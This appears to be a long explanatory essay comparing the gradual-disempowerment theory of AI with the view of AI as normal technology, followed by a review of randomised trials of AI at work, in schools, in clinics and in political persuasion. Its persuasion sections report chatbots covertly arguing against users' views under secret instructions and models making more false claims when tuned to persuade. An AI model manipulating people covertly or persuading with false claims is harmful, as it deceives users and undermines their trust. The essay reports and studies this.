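Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, by voting, striking and boycotting companies. Institutions also serve people because they cannot run without human work, attention and consent. People overlook this second reason because they have never lived with institutions that could run without them. It applies to governments, to newspapers, which need readers, and to shops, which need customers who have earned some money.

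AI reduces institutions' need for people wherever it does a job better or more cheaply. That also weakens deliberate controls such as strikes. This could happen without a hostile machine or a sudden leap in ability, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and every manager, editor and minister who bought one had a good reason. In the worst case Kulveit and colleagues describe, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may struggle to feed themselves, but an economy or a democracy could stop working properly long before that.

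### The economy, the media and the state

In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People therefore do most of the producing and most of the buying. If AI did the work instead, the money now paid to workers would go to whoever owned the AI, and businesses would shift towards serving those owners.

Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures to replace people with AI. A company that has people check every decision may lose to one that doesn't. Training an accountant takes years, whereas a company can copy software for the cost of the computing power. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for their staff, but face few such costs for software. If students expect accountancy to be automated soon, fewer will train for it, and firms will then have to automate it.

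The result need not look like a crisis. People might grow richer, through shares or state payments, while playing a smaller part in economic decisions. In the harsher version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, so necessities become unaffordable even as the economy booms. Rising wages may also be misleading. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

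This part of the theory depends on AI becoming able to do nearly everything. If some valuable tasks still need a person, those tasks become scarce and well paid. The economist Alex Imas expects people to spend more on goods and services that they value because a human provided them. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that even this would be a disaster for developing countries, and that tastes may change.

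Kulveit and colleagues treat the media as part of culture, where ideas compete to spread. Until now, ideas have needed people to pass them on, which limited the damage they could do, because a movement that ruined its followers tended to lose them. If AI systems write, select and increasingly read the material, an idea can spread even if it is of no use to people. An early and harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data. Models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

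The more practical worry for news is that AI may produce new kinds of manipulation faster than readers can learn to recognise them. People took years to learn to distrust spam and crude propaganda accounts. But this is the hardest part of the theory to test, because culture shapes what people want, so nobody has an independent measure of how well culture serves them.

The argument about the state builds on the work of the historical sociologist Charles Tilly. Governments that needed taxes, soldiers and skilled workers had to offer schools and political rights in return. States that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, need their citizens less and can keep the army and the elite loyal by sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government living on taxes from AI companies would behave the same way.

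A hypothetical example shows how a government could come to depend more on taxing profits than wages. Suppose wages make up 60% of national income and the government taxes them at 30%, while profits make up the other 40% and it taxes them at 15%. Its revenue is then 24% of national income, and three-quarters of that comes from wages. If wages fall to 30% of national income and profits rise to 70%, revenue drops to 19.5%. To restore it, the government must raise the tax on profits to about 21%, after which wages supply only 37.5% of its revenue. It would then have more reason to please a few large companies than workers.

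The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Both cases suggest elections can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. But Norway still needs its nurses, teachers and soldiers, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire. No country has yet tested whether elections would still protect people if the state needed almost nobody's labour.

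### How failure in one feeds the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections people usually expect to keep these institutions in check can also spread harm between them. Governments regulate companies, journalists expose governments, and voters respond to both. But for decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes to smoking. Today, companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI own most of the largest social media sites.

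AI could replace much of a country's office work, and local businesses that depended on those workers might then stop advertising. The regional newspaper would lose income and might dismiss the reporter who covered parliament. If AI companies then lobbied against a tax on their profits, few voters would hear about it. The government, short of revenue, might cut unemployment benefits and automate more of its own offices. No single step would be catastrophic, but each would make the next harder to resist. Gradual disempowerment can happen through steps like these alone, without the final shock that Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk involves.

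Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. A basic income paid from taxes on AI would protect people's spending, but it would leave them dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. A ministry with the power to remove AI propaganda could use that power on its critics. These risks justify safeguards, but they are a weak reason to reject such policies, since an unemployed person with no income has even less power over the state than one who receives a basic income.

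### Whether people would resist

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. The omitted feedback includes workers organising, voters punishing governments and judges striking down laws. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

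There is some historical evidence that people respond when their institutions are threatened. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) describes how Americans responded to the industrial monopolies of the late nineteenth century. Journalists exposed abuses, and reformers won antitrust enforcement, the direct election of senators and a professional civil service. The September 2026 dispute over AI suggests that people are responding now too.

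Kulveit's group considered this objection and thinks people may notice the problem but still fail to act together, because those who gain from automation will use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion. The American precedent is also limited because the factories of 1900 could not run without the people who were protesting. If the theory is right, resistance works best while employers and governments still need workers, so waiting until the harm is obvious could be a serious mistake.

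Resistance can also destabilise institutions. Jedlička compares the expectation of powerful AI to a bank run, in which customers who expect a sound bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. That expectation could provoke a conflict before the technology arrives, a break that Jedlička calls a "social singularity". The objection therefore counts against a quiet decline, but not against destabilisation in general. If workers who expect to lose their jobs stop trusting elections, politics may suffer even if the jobs survive.

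### Acemoglu on the direction of technology

Opponents of AI could try to change how companies use it instead of trying to stop it. The economist Daron Acemoglu made the case for this in *Harms of AI* (2021), before ChatGPT existed. He argued that companies and governments were developing AI in ways that strengthened them against workers and citizens, and that the resulting harms were not inherent in the technology. He also acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence that these harms were large or imminent.

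Acemoglu argues that firms may automate too much. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and could produce $14 an hour in another job. A machine that does the same work for $17 an hour saves the firm $3. But society spends $17 to free labour worth only $14, so it loses $3. The firm counts the whole wage as a saving, although $6 of it was only a transfer from the firm to the worker. Acemoglu makes a related point about software that monitors staff, which can let an employer pay less without anybody producing more.

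Acemoglu is also concerned about public debate. Social media companies earn money by holding attention, which their algorithms may do by showing people what they already believe. Governments can use AI to find and discourage dissenters. Workers have often won political rights when employers and elites needed their cooperation, and automation adds to both problems by reducing that need. This is close to Kulveit's argument about the state, but Acemoglu attributes workers' loss of influence to choices that regulation and research funding could change.

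Acemoglu's alternative is AI that makes workers more useful. In testimony to the United States Senate, Acemoglu (2023) gave the example of an electrician who diagnoses a rare fault with an AI tool that draws on similar cases. He doesn't expect companies to build enough of these tools unprompted. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* quotes him as doubting that they will "miraculously appear by themselves", and says that automating call centres often saves firms money without raising productivity.

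If governments could steer AI this way, institutions would still need people, and Kulveit's group fear that need will disappear. But this works only while a person with AI does better than AI alone. In chess, teams of a human and a computer were once thought stronger than computers alone. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human stopped adding anything around 2013. Electricians will probably stay useful for longer than chess players did, because they have to crawl under floors and reassure customers.

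### Why the change may be slow

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out the best-known opposing theory. By "normal", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed whole societies. They distinguish four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, innovation turns the methods into products, adoption is when people and companies decide to use them, and diffusion is their spread through the economy as people change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits, so faster invention doesn't lead to equally fast change in society. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

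A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that having access to an AI system is very different from using it well. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Removing the hardest bottlenecks takes collective action. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the last century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In law, better tools may just help both sides produce longer arguments.

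They also note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that such surveys leave out AI use by company software and probably miss the heaviest users. The share of working hours has since grown quickly but is still small. The national survey that Nordqvist reported put it at 6.3% in May 2026, nearly double the top of the earlier range.

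Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the theory in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* when they founded the research organisation STABL in November. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will set the pace. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and with people who want to keep institutions as they are. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Sceptics tend to stop at that point, but Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether regulators could make the trials faster.

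That question is sensible for drug trials but riskier for other bottlenecks. Requiring an official to sign every welfare decision slows the office down, but it also lets that official refuse. In Kulveit's theory, such people help to keep the state answerable to its citizens. Reformers therefore need to distinguish forms that nobody reads from steps at which a person can object. Abolishing the unread forms brings the benefits of AI sooner, but abolishing the chance to object may contribute to disempowerment.

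### Why slow change is no dismissal of the danger

Narayanan and Kapoor warn of inequality like that caused by earlier technologies in capitalist societies, although critics of alarm about AI sometimes cite them as though they had shown that it is harmless. The guide also describes AI's social effects as harder to predict than its abilities. For instance, few observers foresaw how many people would form attachments to chatbots.

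Their reassurance about speed also applies mainly to jobs. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal can use a new model against it on the day the model comes out, and a forger can start just as quickly. These harms depend mainly on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.

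Kapoor and Narayanan's main answer is resilience, which Kapoor and colleagues call the "most neglected" defence. Software companies already pay outsiders to report flaws, which the companies then repair. Kapoor and Narayanan would extend such help to schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which have little capacity to defend themselves. They prefer this to restricting powerful models because they expect freely available models to catch up within months, though they accept that restrictions can give defenders a little time.

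To counter forgery and propaganda, Weyl and colleagues recommend signed digital records that show how a picture or recording was made. They also describe Cofacts, a Taiwanese project in which volunteers check claims that circulate on a messaging app. But they warn that protective systems can themselves do harm. India's digital identity scheme helped hundreds of millions of people open bank accounts, yet authentication failures denied some of the poorest their food rations, and a less democratic government could use the scheme for surveillance.

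Governments have neglected resilience partly because it needs many organisations to cooperate, while restricting a handful of AI companies needs only one decision. This difficulty weakens the case for relying on resilience. Slow government holds back AI, but it is also dangerous if it leaves schools and hospitals unprepared. People on both sides of the debate still see a need for this work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how job losses could lead to a gradual loss of control, and many of the remedies it proposes are also social, including support for people's basic needs.

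### Whether AI can remove its own bottlenecks

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the writer and doctor Scott Alexander and colleagues object to Narayanan and Kapoor's use of cautious institutions as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, such as reoffending, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that mistakes can have serious consequences. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

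Alexander's group reply that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that chatbots let individuals bypass their institutions. They cite one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The surveys evidently measured different things, and none shows that doctors are handing over decisions.

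However, informal use of AI may be enough to cause destabilisation. A minister who adopts a chatbot's bad policy can damage an economy even if the ministry has not reorganised its work around AI. The AI Futures Project also argues that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter far more than other users. AI companies face little regulation and can immediately use a new model to build the next one. A superintelligent system could then help its owners influence officials and reduce bureaucracy.

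Greater intelligence removes some bottlenecks more effectively than others. An AI system can fill in a planning application in seconds, but only a legislature can repeal the planning law. The owners of AI may persuade legislators to repeal it, a political danger that exists with or without superintelligence. Governments can also act quickly against AI companies. Weyl and colleagues describe how the American government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to stop foreigners using its two most capable models, and the company switched them off for every customer within hours.

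Competition is a more convincing reason to expect bottlenecks to weaken, because it affects even people who would prefer to wait. Kulveit and colleagues quote the political scientist M. MacInnes and co-authors: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." A country that keeps human control of its army may fear a rival that doesn't. Hospitals face less competitive pressure because they need licences and can lose lawsuits. Competition can also favour waiting, since a firm that adopts unreliable software may fall behind more patient competitors. Human involvement would therefore probably disappear sooner from armies, financial trading and online media than from courts or clinics.

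Much also depends on whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improvement to overcome the bottlenecks outside AI, but they concede that their theory is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself. Amodei said in September 2026 that AI was already speeding up the development of its successors. Two months later, Kapoor and colleagues reported that expert reviewers had firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. These two reports can both be true, because much of the work of building AI is programming with results that are easy to check.

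### What would tell the theories apart

Gradual disempowerment is a theory of slow change, so slow adoption alone does not refute it. A wave of redundancies would not refute the normal-technology view either, if governments responded well and people kept their political power. The most useful observations are about who makes decisions and whether people can reverse those decisions.

| What to watch | Would support gradual disempowerment | Would support AI as a normal technology |
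|---|---|---|
| Medicine, law and public administration | AI makes the decisions and experienced staff leave within a few years | Staff use AI for notes and second opinions but remain responsible for decisions |
| Labour's share of national income | A long fall that continues despite efforts to stop it | Little change, or a fall that new jobs or policies reverse |
| Governments' reliance on taxes from wages | It falls, and governments take less notice of voters | It stays high, or falls without any loss of accountability |
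| The response to a serious AI failure | Institutions keep the system because they can't manage without it | Institutions withdraw or repair it, and the new rules last |

In regulated fields, it would be more useful to count how often a doctor or an official overrules the software than how many professionals use AI. If overrides fell almost to zero, either the software would have become excellent or people would have stopped checking it. Auditing a sample of cases could show which.

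Labour's share of income is easier to measure but may fall too late to give warning. If wages rise before they collapse, the share could stay high for years. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker trade unions or higher rents. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make.

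Tax records are the most direct evidence on the argument about the state. Income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, mostly from wages, so the government still depends heavily on its citizens' work, which Kulveit's group think protects them. A fall in that dependence would be a warning but not proof of harm, because the theory also predicts that governments would then become less responsive, for instance by ignoring court rulings or cutting services that most voters want. If several countries came to rely on taxes from AI companies and their citizens could still vote governments out and change policy, the central claim about the state would look much weaker.

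## What controlled experiments show about help and persuasion

Experiments can answer narrow questions within weeks, while tax records and labour statistics may take decades to show which theory is right. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets an AI tool and who doesn't. The two groups are alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably due to the tool. Researchers have run such trials in offices, classrooms and clinics, and have also tested how well AI can change people's political opinions.

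A standard deviation measures how spread out people's scores are. An average person who gains one standard deviation overtakes about a third of the group. A 95% confidence interval is the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well. If that range includes zero, the trial has not shown that the tool made any difference.

### Office work and customer service

In late 2025, an experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 a simulated work task. They had to work out from several documents what had gone wrong in a business and email a solution to a fictional boss, for up to about $18 in gift cards. A randomly chosen group was given a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among participants with little education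 beyond high school and by 0.83 among better-educated participants. This cut the better-educated group's lead from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14, closing three-quarters of the gap.

In most studies inside companies, the weakest performers gain most from AI. In one that Cruces and colleagues review, a company gave an AI assistant to customer-support agents, who then resolved 15% more issues an hour. Novices and less skilled agents resolved at least 30% more, while the most experienced gained little. But when researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser, average revenue and profit did not change significantly. The stronger entrepreneurs gained and the weaker ones lost, perhaps because an owner has to judge which advice to follow.

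In another trial, half of 7,137 office workers got Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant inside their email, document and meeting software, for six months. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), some of whose authors work for Microsoft, reports that workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, including those who hardly used it. A 2026 revision puts the saving at 1.4 hours, or 12%, according to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*. Time in meetings did not change significantly. Workers need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting, but not to answer email faster. The result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations change more slowly than the tools they buy.

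Copilot helps a person who stays in charge, whereas *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that dealt with customers itself. In August 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba had 302 customer-service workers supervise the agent while it handled standard queries, which made up less than a tenth of the total. Another 345 workers handled all queries themselves. The agent made chats shorter, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to the chats it was allowed to handle.

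Supervisors could usually rescue a chat when the agent met a problem it couldn't solve. They did worse when the software called them in because a customer was already annoyed, partly because they put less effort into those chats. But they had more attention for the queries the agent did not handle. Across all chats, service became faster and quality hardly changed.

### Programming

The best-known trial of AI in programming found that it made people slower. In early 2025, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers knew their code unusually well, having worked for an average of five years on projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Tasks took 19% longer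 with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save them time (Rogelberg, *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, 2026).

That result is now out of date because the tools have improved so much. METR (2026) repeated the experiment, starting in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten programmers who had taken part before (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less among the 47 newcomers (from 15% less to 9% more).

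METR considers even these figures unreliable, because a growing number of programmers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to join for this reason, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also deterred people. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI would have helped most, and the true time saving was probably larger.

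It is less clear which programmers gain most. In three company experiments with 4,867 programmers, summarised by Cruces and colleagues, an AI assistant raised completed tasks by 26%, and the less experienced gained more. But an observational analysis of more than 160,000 programmers found gains mainly among the experienced. Beginners may gain most from a tool that suggests the next line, while experienced programmers may be better at directing an agent and noticing its mistakes.

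Speed is also an incomplete measure, because people take on different work when they have AI. A researcher might build an interactive display of data that would never have been worth making by hand. METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they create with AI. But self-reports are a weak substitute for a trial, because the programmers in the 2025 trial wrongly expected AI to speed them up.

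The refusals also show that a tool can become hard to withdraw well before anybody has lost the skill it replaces. These programmers could still work without AI, and several did, but one compared working that way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

### Teaching, and what people can do afterwards

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in which 165 pupils at five British secondary schools got help by text chat while they worked on a mathematics website. Some chatted with human tutors. For others, Google's LearnLM model drafted the messages, and a tutor revised each one until it was good enough to send. The pupils helped by LearnLM later solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had human tutors alone. This is encouraging because human tutoring is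 a demanding standard, but the trial was small and the companies were testing their own product. A tutor also read every LearnLM message before it was sent, so the trial is better evidence that AI can help tutors than that it can replace them.

Pupils who use an ordinary chatbot alone may learn less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial published by Bastani and colleagues in 2025, in which some high-school pupils could use GPT-4 freely while practising mathematics. They did much better than other pupils during practice but worse in the exam, which they took without AI. A version that guided pupils like a tutor partly prevented the loss.

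Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar loss among American adults after about 15 minutes. Participants worked through a series of fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems.

| Trial | While AI was available | After it was gone |
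|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 pupils | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment, 305 adults | Better | Solved 57% of problems, against 74% without earlier AI use |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment, 585 adults | Better | Solved 71%, against 77% |
| Cruces and colleagues, less educated | 1.24 standard deviations better | 0.17 better |
| Cruces and colleagues, better educated | 0.83 standard deviations better | No clear difference |

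The second fractions experiment is more reliable than the first, which excluded people who solved too few of the early problems but let weak participants in the AI group pass that screening by asking the chatbot. The second screened people with a test taken without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six. People who had used AI also skipped more problems in both experiments, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a loss of persistence, but in the second the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

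How people used the chatbot seems to affect how well they did later without it. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the chatbot. Participants chose how to use it, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly reports that people solving logic puzzles asked for help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was removed.

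The Argentine trial shows that losing skills to AI is not inevitable. Its participants earned more for a better answer and had to write a reply that fitted the documents. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot with little effort of their own still scored well on the task, but only those who combined heavy use with effort did markedly better on the follow-up questions. In the fractions experiments, participants were paid the same even if they typed "answer?" and copied the result. Schools and employers can therefore use what they reward to influence whether people lose skills to AI.

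### Medicine

Medical trials show a large gap between the medical knowledge in AI systems and the benefit to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that enrolled 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. Researchers assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors, to keep patient records with or without an AI system that checked their decisions. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

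A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible. Expert reviewers found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits at the same chain of clinics, also found fewer clinical errors with AI. But most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinic does, so better decisions may hardly change the results after two weeks. Even a small benefit could be worth four cents a patient.

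The officers also often ignored the system. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which it raised its most serious warning, and judged about 92% of its advice safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of these cases. The experts thought the officer's choice to follow it or not was justified in 28% of them.

Members of the public had even more trouble. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Chatbots given the full descriptions named a relevant condition 95% of the time on their own, but people using the same chatbots did so less than 35% of the time. People who relied on a search engine or their own knowledge did better than the chatbot users. All groups chose the right course of action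 about equally often, and most of their choices were wrong.

Users often left out symptoms, and the chatbots gave inconsistent advice. Two people described symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The trial used GPT-4o and two other models from 2024, so it is weak evidence about how well today's chatbots would do. It does show that a chatbot's high score on a medical exam doesn't prove that patients will benefit from using it.

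Doctors have had mixed results. In a trial of 50 American doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnosing written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports another trial, in which 92 doctors planned patients' treatment. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. General cardiologists made fewer errors with a Google model called AMIE, but they reported medically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its answers. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* gives this as a reason for not yet using such systems without a doctor.

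If AI alone keeps outscoring doctors who use it, hospitals will have a reason to remove the doctor, which is the kind of pressure Kulveit's group describes. These scores don't justify removing doctors yet, because a written case is much easier for a machine than a frightened patient who forgets to mention a symptom. But the evidence that AI helps medicine may also come to support employing fewer people in it.

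### AI against debate champions

AI already persuades people better than experts do, at least by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral.

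| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Knew the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues and did eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters | Eight more hours studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
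| Leading AI models | Instructions to supply information | About 13 |

No individual did reliably better than the AI average, even though the best people could win £1,000. The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They replied at once with about 294 words, whereas debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

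The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were barely more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. The accuracy of AI persuasion therefore depends mainly on whoever builds and instructs the model, because the audience provides little check on it.

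In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while talking with AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers asked participants about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating.

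Two large studies from 2025 had already pointed to the problem with accuracy. Hackenburg and co-authors, writing in *Science*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Lin and co-authors, writing in *Nature*, had chatbots argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Supporters of Donald Trump who talked with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the shifts in Canada and Poland were larger. Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

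### Eight weeks of quiet argument

These experiments pay people to sit through an argument, which few would choose to do otherwise. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, such as web search and a voice mode, and gave 3,160 voters in California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week with it, on any subject.

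In one randomly chosen group, the chatbot followed secret instructions to argue against each person's earlier view of a universal basic income whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. A second group used the ordinary chatbot throughout. A third group used the ordinary chatbot and ended with one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds on the same policy.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, that would be a change of about 1 percentage point for the covert campaign and 21 for the open conversation. The interval for the covert campaign runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so the campaign might have won no votes.

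Part of the explanation is that the chatbot had few openings to bring up the policy. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page. Even then, four in ten never saw a mention. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings did not change their minds more. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation on the policy, compared with 212 in the open group. Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried covert persuasion might lose customers.

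The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could swing an election by adding a line to its chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about more determined efforts, because Velez and colleagues kept the chatbot restrained and did not train the model to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. On the other hand, few people have firm views on the policy, and party loyalties are probably harder to shift.

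The effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters a campaign reaches. If a campaign could get 5% of voters into an open conversation as effective as this one, it would move the total by about 1 point. With the 4-point shift from the American election study, the total would move by 0.2 points. The campaign would also have to hold the conversations shortly before polling day, because most of the effect fades. Shifts this small can still decide a close election. At present, few people talk to chatbots about elections. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

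### Talking people out of false beliefs

AI persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In an experiment that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in *Science* in 2024, about 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 then answered those reasons with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Corrections written for a general audience can't respond to each person's own evidence.

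The result has held up. Boissin and co-authors found in 2025 that such conversations also reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a person, so the effect doesn't depend on trust in machines. Velez and colleagues cite a November 2026 review of nine trials that found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations, slightly more than the effect of their own open conversation.

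AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, as Hackenburg and colleagues note when reviewing earlier research, so the benefit depends on what the model's owner wants it to argue. It also has the same limit as covert persuasion, since someone sure that the moon landings were faked has little reason to ask a chatbot for a rebuttal. Correction is probably most useful for people who are unsure and want to check a claim, because they start the conversation themselves.

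### What trials miss

Small trials are a poor way to detect destabilisation, as the example of automated hiring in one town illustrated. Both groups in a trial live in the same economy and under the same government, so a trial can measure a benefit precisely and still miss damage that affects everybody.

The support agents resolved 15% more issues an hour, so a company that employed 100 agents could manage with 87 if the number of customers' problems stayed the same. A trial would measure the gain but not any loss of the other 13 jobs, because the employer keeps both groups at work until the trial ends. The Argentine result has the same limit. A chatbot that lets less educated people do nearly as well as graduates might raise their pay, lower the graduates' pay, or lead employers to hire fewer of both, and Cruces and colleagues do not establish which of these would happen.

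Persuasion experiments also leave out the opponent's response. A campaign that gained a point with chatbots would soon face a rival using them too, and the two effects might cancel out. The election could still suffer if voters grew tired of arguing with chatbots and stopped listening to anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when both sides need the same few models, the companies that own them can decide which positions their models can be used to promote. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents.

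Trials can underestimate benefits for similar reasons. Copilot did not shorten meetings over a six-month trial, but a company that redesigned its work around AI might eliminate many of them. A trial that gives the tool to half the staff can't show this, because the other half still works the old way.

Trials are too small to detect rare harms. A rule of thumb in statistics is that if none of n people suffers a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The AI group in the Kenyan analysis had 4,693 patients, so a harm that struck one patient in 1,600 could easily have gone unseen. Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, a harm that common would affect about 750,000 people. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions might take more than 100,000 patients.

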